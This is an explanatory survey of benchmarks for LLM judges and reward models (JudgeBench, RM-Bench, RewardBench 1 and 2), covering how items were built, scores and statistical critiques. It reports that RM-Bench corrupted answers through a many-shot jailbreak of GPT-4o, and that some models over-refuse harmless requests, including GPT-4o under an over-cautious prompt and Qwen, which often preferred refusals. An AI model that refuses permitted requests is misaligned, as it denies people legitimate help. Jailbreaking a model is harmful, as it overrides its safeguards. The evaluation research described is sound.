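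| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench: logic puzzles and similar problems |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench: competition problems |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench: programming contest problems |

For the knowledge pairs, Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions from each subject and collected five responses to each. Only 347 of the 1,400 questions had both right and wrong responses, and they kept 11 per subject. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance that *k* responses include both kinds is

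1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With five responses, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect one is 94% for a question that GPT-4o gets right half the time, 41% for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 5% for one it gets right 99% of the time. The method therefore favours questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues expect the resulting pairs to be hard to judge, because a model that cannot answer a question reliably should have trouble telling its own right and wrong answers apart.

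The second check by GPT-4o-mini removed 2.3% of the 7,000 knowledge responses. Without this check, a judge could have picked the labelled winner in some pairs from format alone.

There are three reasons to take both responses from one model. A weak model's mistakes would be too easy to spot next to a strong model's answer. Models also have recognisable styles, which a judge might use instead of checking the content. And judges often favour their own responses, which would distort the scores if the judge had written only one of the two. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) found, as expected, that judges comparing responses about images had much more trouble telling right reasoning from wrong when one model had written both responses at similar length and in a similar style.

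Length is not a useful cue in JudgeBench either. The correct responses average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. Individual pairs are less closely matched. Li and colleagues found that only 169 of the 350 pairs have responses within about 15% of each other in length. In the other 181, the correct response is the longer one 49.7% of the time, so a judge that always chose the longer response would do no better than chance. JudgeBench also suits controlled experiments because the same model wrote both responses in each pair. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* notes that researchers can vary the style or length of the responses without also changing which model wrote them.

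 The benchmark introduced in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has the same control built in from the start.

### The original results

The table gives the scores that Tan and colleagues reported for some of the judges. The prompt told the language models to write their own answer before comparing the two responses. Every judge except the two Skywork reward models had to be right with the responses in both orders.

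| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
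| Skywork reward model, 8B | 59.1% | 64.3% | 76.8% | 50.0% | 62.3% |

Models trained to reason at length before answering did best. More reasoning raised o3-mini's score by 20 points on the logic puzzles but by less than five on the knowledge questions, perhaps because longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact.

The five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Four of them got exactly half the coding pairs right, no better than guessing. Overall, the 8B Skywork model still scored 21 points higher than the Llama model it was built from, which scored 40.9% as a prompted judge. Tan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one. But part of the gap comes from the both-order rule, which can lower a prompted judge's score but not a reward model's.

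Some older models fine-tuned as judges did very badly for reasons that have little to do with judgement. PandaLM scored 13.1%, but it called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. Its context window was also only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long responses.

To check that the benchmark was large enough, the JudgeBench paper expanded the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. Individual scores moved by up to about four points, but the ranking of the six judges tested stayed the same.

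### The handicap of the model that wrote the pairs

Using a single model to write the responses removes one bias but adds another, because the pairs come from questions that GPT-4o answers correctly only some of the time. The pairs should therefore be harder for GPT-4o than for an equally good judge with different weaknesses. Tan and colleagues tested this by repeating the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the responses, which gave 270 pairs.

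| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude's score fell by almost 20 points on the pairs it had written, while GPT-4o's fell by less than three on the same pairs. Each model scored lower than the other on its own pairs.

A simple model gives the size of the handicap. Suppose a judge's score is its ability, minus the difficulty of the set, minus a handicap *h* if it wrote the pairs, and that *h* is the same for both models. Let *a* be Claude's ability minus GPT-4o's. The two comparisons then give

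*a* + *h* = 64.3 − 56.6 = 7.7,

−*a* + *h* = 53.9 − 44.8 = 9.1.

So *h* is 8.4 points and *a* is −0.7, each with a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the four scores are independent. On this estimate, the two models were about equally good judges, and Claude's lead on JudgeBench came entirely from GPT-4o's handicap. The estimate also implies that Claude's pairs are about 11 points harder than GPT-4o's for a judge that wrote neither set. This may be partly because Claude's pairs include a larger share of knowledge questions.

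Tan and colleagues think the bias affects only the model that wrote the pairs, and they found similar gaps between the other judges on both sets. A fair comparison of judges on JudgeBench would therefore leave out GPT-4o or test it on the Claude pairs.

### Scores in 2026

Li and colleagues ran 17 judges on the 350 original pairs in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 90.9%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4%. These models ran at low reasoning effort and gave only a verdict with probabilities.

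The new figures come from showing each pair once, in a random order, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores. JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities and writes no text, scored 78.6% in a single order but was right in both orders on only 74.0% of pairs. GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs when the responses were swapped, so it must have been right in both orders on at least 92% of them, 11 points above the best score that Tan and colleagues reported.

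JudgeBench is close to saturated for the strongest judges. The scores of GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 differ by only eight pairs out of 350, and some of the pairs that GPT-6 misses have questionable labels. GPT-6 judged 41 of the 42 coding pairs and 94 of the 98 reasoning pairs correctly, so most of its errors are in knowledge and mathematics. It also scored 94.7% on 170 of the pairs written by Claude, which had been much harder for the judges of 2024.

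Weaker judges still have plenty of room to improve on JudgeBench. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.0%, and a newer 8B reward model from Skywork scored 71.1%, although the same reward model reached 94.0% on pairs from RewardBench, a broader benchmark. Li and colleagues also tested open models that, like JEV, return only a decision, and the best of them scored 82.6%. JudgeBench can therefore still help someone choose a cheap judge. For the strongest judges, a high score mainly shows that they can catch the mistakes of a model from 2024, and they now have to grade much stronger models. The same method can produce harder pairs if a newer model writes the responses and the questions are hard enough that it gets some of them wrong.

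### Judging compared with solving

Checking an answer should be easier than finding one, since one of the two responses the judge sees is correct. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly.

| Model | Overall: solving | Overall: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
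| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, models that were better at solving the questions were also better at judging answers to them, with a correlation of 0.99 across only four models. Solving and judging accuracy are not directly comparable, even though the percentages are similar. Guessing succeeds 10% of the time on a ten-option question, but a judge that guesses can score 25% or more. The both-order rule, on the other hand, lowers the judging score. GPT-4o's solving accuracy is also near 50% partly because the benchmark contains only questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

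All four models were clearly better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them. The scoring rule applies equally to every category, so it does not explain why coding and mathematics differ. Tan and colleagues suggest that programs are harder to evaluate than mathematical solutions, where logical errors are easier to spot.

The evidence for mathematics is weaker than they imply. Their table gives Llama a solving score of 63.27% in mathematics and 67.86% in reasoning, but the two figures have evidently been swapped. A score of 63.27% is impossible on the 56 mathematics questions but matches 62 of the 98 reasoning questions, while 67.86% is 38 of 56. With the corrected figure, which the table above uses, Llama judged just one more mathematics question correctly than it solved. Claude judged three more. Only GPT-4o and Gemini were much better at judging mathematics questions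 than at solving them.

Later results suggest that judges struggle with code when they have to work out what a program does. Li and colleagues distinguish verdicts that a judge can read directly from the text from verdicts that it has to derive. JEV was right on all 297 of the RewardBench coding pairs they used, where the bug is visible in the code, but on only 76.2% of the JudgeBench coding pairs. Judges that reason, such as o3-mini and GPT-6, have largely overcome this difficulty.

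If judging depends on solving the question, a judge should improve when it has to solve it first. Li, Peng and Xu (2026) tested this in *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging*, using Qwen 3-8B on 246 test pairs. The model wrote its own solution without seeing either response, then checked each response against that solution separately. It scored 70.7%, compared with 58.5% when it compared the two responses in both orders and 66.7% when it reasoned step by step about the pair. The four-point difference between solving first and step-by-step reasoning was not statistically significant, so most of the gain may come from reasoning of any kind.

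### ReasoningJudgeBench

JudgeBench covers few kinds of reasoning and takes its questions from only three sources. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, applied the same method to a wider range and produced ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs in four groups:

- **Multi-hop reasoning** (598 pairs) requires several linked steps, as in formal logic, science questions and reading comprehension from professional exams.
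- **Mathematics** (260 pairs) uses olympiad and other competition problems, along with multi-step arithmetic.
- **Domain knowledge** (300 pairs) draws on SuperGPQA, a set of questions from 285 academic disciplines.
- **Everyday reasoning** (325 pairs) covers causes, ambiguous sentences, word order and common sense.

GPT-4o wrote 20 responses to each question. Xu and colleagues then paired a correct response with an incorrect one, choosing the two closest in length. GPT-4o produced only 15 usable pairs from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, so the researchers added pairs written by GPT-4.1 mini.

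The larger number of responses changes which questions are kept. A question that GPT-4o gets right 95% of the time has a 23% chance of producing a mixed set of five responses, but a 64% chance of producing a mixed set of 20. ReasoningJudgeBench can therefore include more questions that GPT-4o nearly always gets right, with one of its rare wrong answers as the incorrect response in the pair.

OpenAI's o1 scored highest in 2025, at 73.1%, followed by o4-mini at 69.4%. GPT-4o scored 45.3%. As in JudgeBench, a judge has to be right with the two answers shown in either order. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 26.5% of pairs when the order was swapped, so its average accuracy in a single order was about 58.5%. The wider range of questions revealed a weakness in o1 that JudgeBench could not. The model scored 90.4% on mathematics but only 58.2% on everyday reasoning, its worst group.

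Xu and colleagues also trained a 7B judge, J4R, to ignore the order of the responses. During training, the model judged each pair 16 times in each order, and the reward for each verdict depended on how it compared with the others in the same order and with all 32. This raised its JudgeBench score from 49.1% to 56.9%, slightly above the 56.6% that Tan and colleagues had reported for GPT-4o. The share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 68.9% to 81.1%. If malformed replies are ignored, these figures imply that its average accuracy in a single order was 64.7% before training and 66.3% after. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the same verdict in both orders, and the judge became only slightly better at picking the correct answer.

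## Small errors and misleading style: RM-Bench

JudgeBench takes both responses in a pair from the same model, so a judge cannot pick the winner by its style. RM-Bench (2024), a benchmark for reward models, deliberately varies style so that style favours the correct response in some comparisons and the incorrect one in others. The reward model with the highest average in 2024 was right 89% of the time when the correct response was more elaborate, but only 47% of the time when the incorrect response was more elaborate.

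Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to remove a fault in earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks often paired a chosen response from a strong model with a rejected one from a weak model, because this was cheaper. On such pairs, a reward model can do well just by recognising the strong model's style.

RM-Bench gives the example of a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but the score fell only to 4.47. When the false sentence also had a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66, more than the true one. The model gets full credit for scoring the true sentence above the first false one, despite the tiny margin, and no credit for the comparison with the longer false one.

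### How the pairs are made

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four domains. GPT-4o wrote all the responses except the harmful answers in the last row of the table.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | Correct answer | The same answer with an error added |
| Code | 228 | Program that passes the tests | Program that fails them |
| Mathematics | 529 | Solution that matches the answer key | Solution that does not |
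| Safety, harmless requests | 157 | Helpful answer | Refusal |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | Refusal | Harmful answer |

For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval. They then had it corrupt each answer using a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt whose examples lead a model to continue a pattern it might otherwise resist. One of the 23 examples includes the false claim that the human knee has a third cruciate ligament. People checked that each original answer was correct and that the corrupted one contained an error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed.

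Liu and colleagues report 183 surviving prompts in their text but 129 in their table. *RM-R1* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test other reward models, also reports 129. The original chat results, however, match 183. Each of the three chat accuracies is computed from three comparisons per prompt, which makes 549 comparisons for 183 prompts and 387 for 129. One of the top model's accuracies, 33.88%, equals 186 out of 549, and no whole number out of 387 gives that percentage. The original chat scores therefore seem to come from a larger set than the one later researchers use, so old and new chat scores are not strictly comparable.

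The code and mathematics pairs come from sampling GPT-4o repeatedly, as in JudgeBench. In one coding pair, the function must round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14.

The harmless safety requests, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, only sound alarming. An over-cautious system prompt made GPT-4o refuse them. For the harmful requests, Liu and colleagues got the rejected answers from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. Those 284 pairs have the fault that Liu and colleagues set out to remove, because a different, weaker model wrote the rejected response. The two responses also differ widely in content, since one helps and the other declines. The top reward model scored 96% on safety. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that the safety pairs in RewardBench 2, a newer general benchmark,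 exposed far more weaknesses in reward models than RM-Bench's did.

### The matrix of style and substance

GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown. Liu and colleagues kept these answers as the most elaborate version. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected responses, which form nine comparisons. A reward model needs to score only the six responses, but a pairwise judge would need 18 calls per prompt to make every comparison in both orders, or nearly 24,000 for the whole benchmark.

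The results go into a 3 by 3 matrix. Number the styles 1 for concise, 2 for detailed and 3 for Markdown, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be the accuracy when the chosen response is in style *i* and the rejected one in style *j*. Then

easy = (*A*₂₁ + *A*₃₁ + *A*₃₂)/3,

normal = (*A*₁₁ + *A*₂₂ + *A*₃₃)/3,

hard = (*A*₁₂ + *A*₁₃ + *A*₂₃)/3.

In easy comparisons the correct response is the more elaborate one, in normal comparisons the styles match, and in hard comparisons the incorrect response is more elaborate. Here is a matrix with invented figures for a reward model that likes long, formatted answers:

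| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| **Chosen: detailed** | 92% | 74% | 42% |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | 97% | 90% | 78% |

Easy accuracy is (92 + 97 + 90)/3 = 93%, normal accuracy is (70 + 74 + 78)/3 = 74%, and hard accuracy is (30 + 12 + 42)/3 = 28%. Their average is 65%.

The average can hide style bias, because a preference for elaborate responses raises easy accuracy while it lowers hard accuracy. A reward model that chose only by how elaborate a response was would score 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and about 50% on normal ones, averaging 50%. Liu and colleagues use hard accuracy to test whether a model judges by substance alone, but a preference for short, plain responses also raises it. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of the bias.

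The three styles do not cleanly separate length from formatting, because there is no short Markdown version and removing the Markdown also shortened the responses. In the safety domain, the chosen responses shrank from 385 tokens to 172 on average. Removing formatting marks cannot alone explain a drop that large, although Liu and colleagues had asked GPT-4o not to alter the content. The strength of the style cue also varies by domain. In chat, the concise responses average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351 or more. In code, the concise responses average about 500 tokens and the Markdown ones about 660.

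Responses in the same style can still differ in length. In chat, the detailed and Markdown versions of the wrong answers are about 16% longer than those of the right answers, so a reward model biased towards length can score lower even in normal comparisons. A summary a tenth as long as the original might also leave out the planted error, making both concise responses correct. The checks that Liu and colleagues describe for chat took place before the responses were rewritten.

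### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. The table shows the top three by average score and two others with unusual profiles. SOLAR is a chat model that they used as a reward model.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
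| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |

The top three models have nearly the same average score but differ by almost ten points on hard comparisons. SOLAR scored higher on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it tends to score plainer responses higher. The Tulu model's judgments depend almost entirely on style.

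The Skywork model's 46.6% on the hard comparisons is worse than random guessing, as Liu and colleagues point out. But the model was right 74.7% of the time when the styles matched, so it could often detect which response was correct. In the hard comparisons, style often outweighed the differences in content that it could detect.

The overall hard accuracy of 46.6% also understates the bias in most domains. The model's hard accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in mathematics, an average of 31%. Since the four domains count equally, the overall figure implies about 93% in safety.

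Equal weighting also gives the 129 chat prompts as much influence as the 529 mathematics problems. For a chat accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is between 5.0 and 8.6 points, depending on how closely the three comparisons for each prompt agree.

Much of the bias comes from the training data. Liu and colleagues tested four Tulu reward models of the same size, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different source. The gap between easy and hard accuracy was 16 points for the model trained on Nectar, a collection of ranked responses, and 71 points for the model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares anonymous models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the longer response is chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and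 reward.

The training method made a smaller difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but it implies a reward for each response:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)),

leaving out terms that do not affect which response wins. Here π is the probability that the trained model gives the response, and π_ref is the probability under the model before this training. On the same four datasets, the DPO models averaged 2 to 5 points more than the ordinary reward models. Without the reference model in the denominator, they lost 6 to 14 points.

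### The link to trained models

A benchmark for reward models is most useful if its scores predict how well language models perform after being trained with those reward models. Liu and colleagues used the four Tulu reward models to train four language models from the same starting point, then tested the language models on mathematics and reasoning, code and safety. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and the language models' performance was 0.55 (*p* = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (*p* = 0.51) for RewardBench.

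This is weak evidence for the "strong" correlation they claim in their abstract. The *p*-values match a test on 12 data points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task. If these points were independent, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for RM-Bench would be about −0.04 to 0.85. The interval for RewardBench, −0.41 to 0.70, overlaps most of it. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code because, they say, models write code in a fairly uniform style. That is plausible, but choosing the measure by task leaves more room for a favourable result.

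The RM-Bench paper also reports that reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced language models that depended less on style. The measure of dependence was how much each language model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic ranking of chat models, fell after an adjustment for length and Markdown. This result is closer to what RM-Bench measures directly, but it again rests on four reward models from one family.

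### Reducing the bias

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. They first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs. They then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's errors on easy, normal and hard comparisons. Using these estimates, they chose weights meant to make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and trained it again. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

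| Domain | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| All domains | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

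Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The model gained 14 points on hard comparisons but lost about as many on easy ones, so it relied less on style without getting better at recognising correct responses. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench itself to set the weights, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other style tests.

The same hard accuracy can have different causes. Before the reweighting, the model scored about 30% on hard comparisons in both chat and code. In chat, it could usually tell right from wrong when the styles matched, but style misled it on the hard comparisons. In code, it was close to guessing even when the styles matched. The reweighting removed the gap between easy and hard accuracy in chat but did not change it in code.

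Length is sometimes a legitimate clue. When one response fully answers a harmless request and the other is a short refusal, the longer response is usually right. The reweighted model lost 44 points on easy comparisons of this kind. Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beats a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of these pairs cut the loss to 13 points without reducing the overall gain on hard comparisons.

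The weights were related to length but had almost no relation to formatting when the two responses in a pair were similar in length. A reward model can therefore improve its hard accuracy mainly by relying less on length. Formatting also matters in at least some models. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM, which suppresses a reward model's internal signals for Markdown, raised one Tulu model's hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered its easy accuracy by 5.5 points.

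### Other biases and newer scores

The only style features RM-Bench varies are length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tulu reward model strongly preferred code with no explanation, and they suspect that phrases such as "think step by step" may also earn undeserved reward. The nine comparisons do not vary either feature. Because RM-Bench contains only text, it also cannot show whether judges of speech rely on misleading acoustic cues. GPT-4o wrote the style versions, so a reward model built on GPT-4o might prefer them for their familiar wording, although none of the reward models in the original tests was built on it.

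Every comparison also pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. RM-Bench can therefore show that style overrides correctness, but not whether a reward model weighs style sensibly when both responses are correct, as it often has to in practice.

Newer reward models do much better in mathematics. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained separate specialists to judge mathematics, code and safety, then used them to teach a single 7B model that writes a critique before its verdict. That model scored 91.3% in mathematics, compared with 71.4% for the best model in the original tests. Most of the gain came from the starting model, a version of Qwen trained to reason, which scored 82.5% before it was taught to judge. In code, the 7B model scored 60.6%, barely above the 59.4% that Nemotron-340B reached in 2024.

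## General response quality: RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench (2024) and its successor, RewardBench 2 (2025), test reward models on a broad mix of tasks and give each model a single overall score. The best reward models now score so high on RewardBench that it no longer separates them. RewardBench 2 is harder. Its scores predict fairly well how much a reward model will help in best-of-N selection, but among competent reward models they hardly predict which one will train the best language model.

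### RewardBench and its saturation

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, gathered most of RewardBench from existing datasets. Its 2,985 pairs form four sections:

| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a strong model, or one with a high rating | Answer from a weaker model, or one with a lower rating |
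| Hard chat | 456 | All 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 close calls from MT-Bench | The same |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request, or help with a harmless one | Harmful answer, or needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematical solution or program | Solution or program with an error |

A fifth section averages the results on older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others. Lambert and colleagues gave it less weight partly because the labels in those datasets are noisy.

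The chat section was easy from the start. In one part, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on chat, but 57.2% on hard chat and 31.3% on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs.

Starling-RM-34B led the ranking when the Allen Institute for AI announced *RewardBench*. By June 2024 its overall score of 81.4 was well behind the 89.0 of ArmoRM, an 8B reward model. INF-ORM, a 70B model, later reached 95.0. Part of this rise comes from later comparisons, such as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), leaving the older datasets out of the average. That change alone lifts ArmoRM from 89.0 to 90.8.

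Training data that overlaps the benchmark is another likely cause. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 of about 80,000 training pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The reasoning section is especially vulnerable because its mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, which OpenAI published as training data for reward models, and its code pairs come from a public set of 164 problems in six programming languages. ArmoRM already scored 97.3% on reasoning in June 2024, compared with 76.8% on hard chat.

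Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the Skywork model trained on the cleaned data still took first place. The reasoning pairs are also easy for a strong general model. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored above 97% on the code pairs in every language and above 90% on mathematics. The paper also cites a concern that the correct mathematical solutions consistently have fewer steps than the incorrect ones, so a judge could do well by preferring short solutions.

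### How RewardBench 2 makes and checks its items

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts to avoid this kind of overlap. About 70% of its 1,865 items start from unreleased questions that real users had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked that none of the prompts appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models.

Outside the ties subset, each RewardBench 2 item has one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model must score the right one highest. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This format lowers scores even when the responses are no harder to tell apart. If a reward model prefers the right response to any single wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it beats all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. In practice the comparisons share a right response, so the drop is somewhat smaller. Malik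 and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and the format may account for more than half of that difference.

| Subset | Items | How the responses were made | How the labels were checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models answered normally or with orders to add subtle errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Models answered a prompt with one added constraint | A program tested the constraint |
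| Mathematics | 183 | Models strong in mathematics answered several times | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Models refused or complied, some after a jailbreak | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Models answered the prompt or an altered version of it | Manual check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote answers with help from AI models | Manual check |

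The factuality labels come only from language models. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. An error that both models miss therefore stays in the benchmark unless someone audits the labels.

The same two models also do surprisingly badly as judges on this subset. The version of GPT-4o that sorted the answers scored 56.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3%, although it had picked the labelled answer in every item that was kept. The judging prompts asked for the best response or a rating from 1 to 10, not for the most accurate response. This difference in wording may explain much of the gap, but it also means that a judge can lose points for weighing accuracy against other qualities.

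To test precise instruction following, RewardBench 2 adds constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to real prompts. All the responses to a prompt come from the same model, as in IF-RewardBench, so that they are similar in general quality. RewardBench 2 excludes constraints that would ruin almost any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

For mathematics prompts, the most common answer among the models served as the reference, and Llama 3.1 8B was used to decide which responses matched it. Neither step is reliable, so a manual check was needed. One prompt is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response calls it acute and scalene, while all three wrong responses call it obtuse.

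RewardBench 2's safety subset does not test whether a reward model favours refusals too often. In every item, the right response declines the request at least in part and the three wrong ones comply, so a model that always favoured refusals would score very well. RewardBench tested for this fault with 250 harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal for 93% of dangerous requests but the helpful answer for only 41.6% of the harmless ones.

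The focus subset reuses LLMBar's method of creating wrong responses by answering a slightly different prompt. In one example, the user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses discuss its effects on post-war diplomacy, the environment and public opinion.

### Scoring ties

Some questions have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should not care much which one it gets. The ties subset tests this with two conditions. Let *R* be the set of right answers, *W* the set of wrong ones and *r* the reward. The first condition is that every right answer outscores every wrong one:

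min *r*(*R*) > max *r*(*W*).

The second is that the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers:

min *r*(*R*) − max *r*(*W*) > max *r*(*R*) − min *r*(*R*).

The score for the subset is a weighted combination of the two. Here are invented rewards from three models:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Green (right) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
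| Violet (right) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Grey (wrong) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Model A meets both conditions. Model B meets only the first, because it separates red from violet more sharply than violet from pink. Model C fails both, since it scores pink above violet.

An ordinary accuracy test would give model B full marks. The trouble with its rewards becomes clear from the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models. It turns a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer one response:

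P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Model B's rewards therefore imply that 98% of people would prefer "red" to "violet", but only 73% would prefer "violet" to "pink". A language model trained on such rewards would learn to answer "red" nearly every time.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

The table shows some of the first results from 2025. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 are general models given a judging prompt, and the other two are trained reward models.

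| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 73.4 | 87.3 |

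Every model in the table did worst on RewardBench 2's precise-instruction subset. INF-ORM, which scored 95.0 on RewardBench, got only 41.9% of these items right. The average gives each subset equal weight, so the 160 precise-instruction items together count as much as the 495 focus items. At a score of 40%, the margin of error on the precise-instruction subset is 7.6 points.

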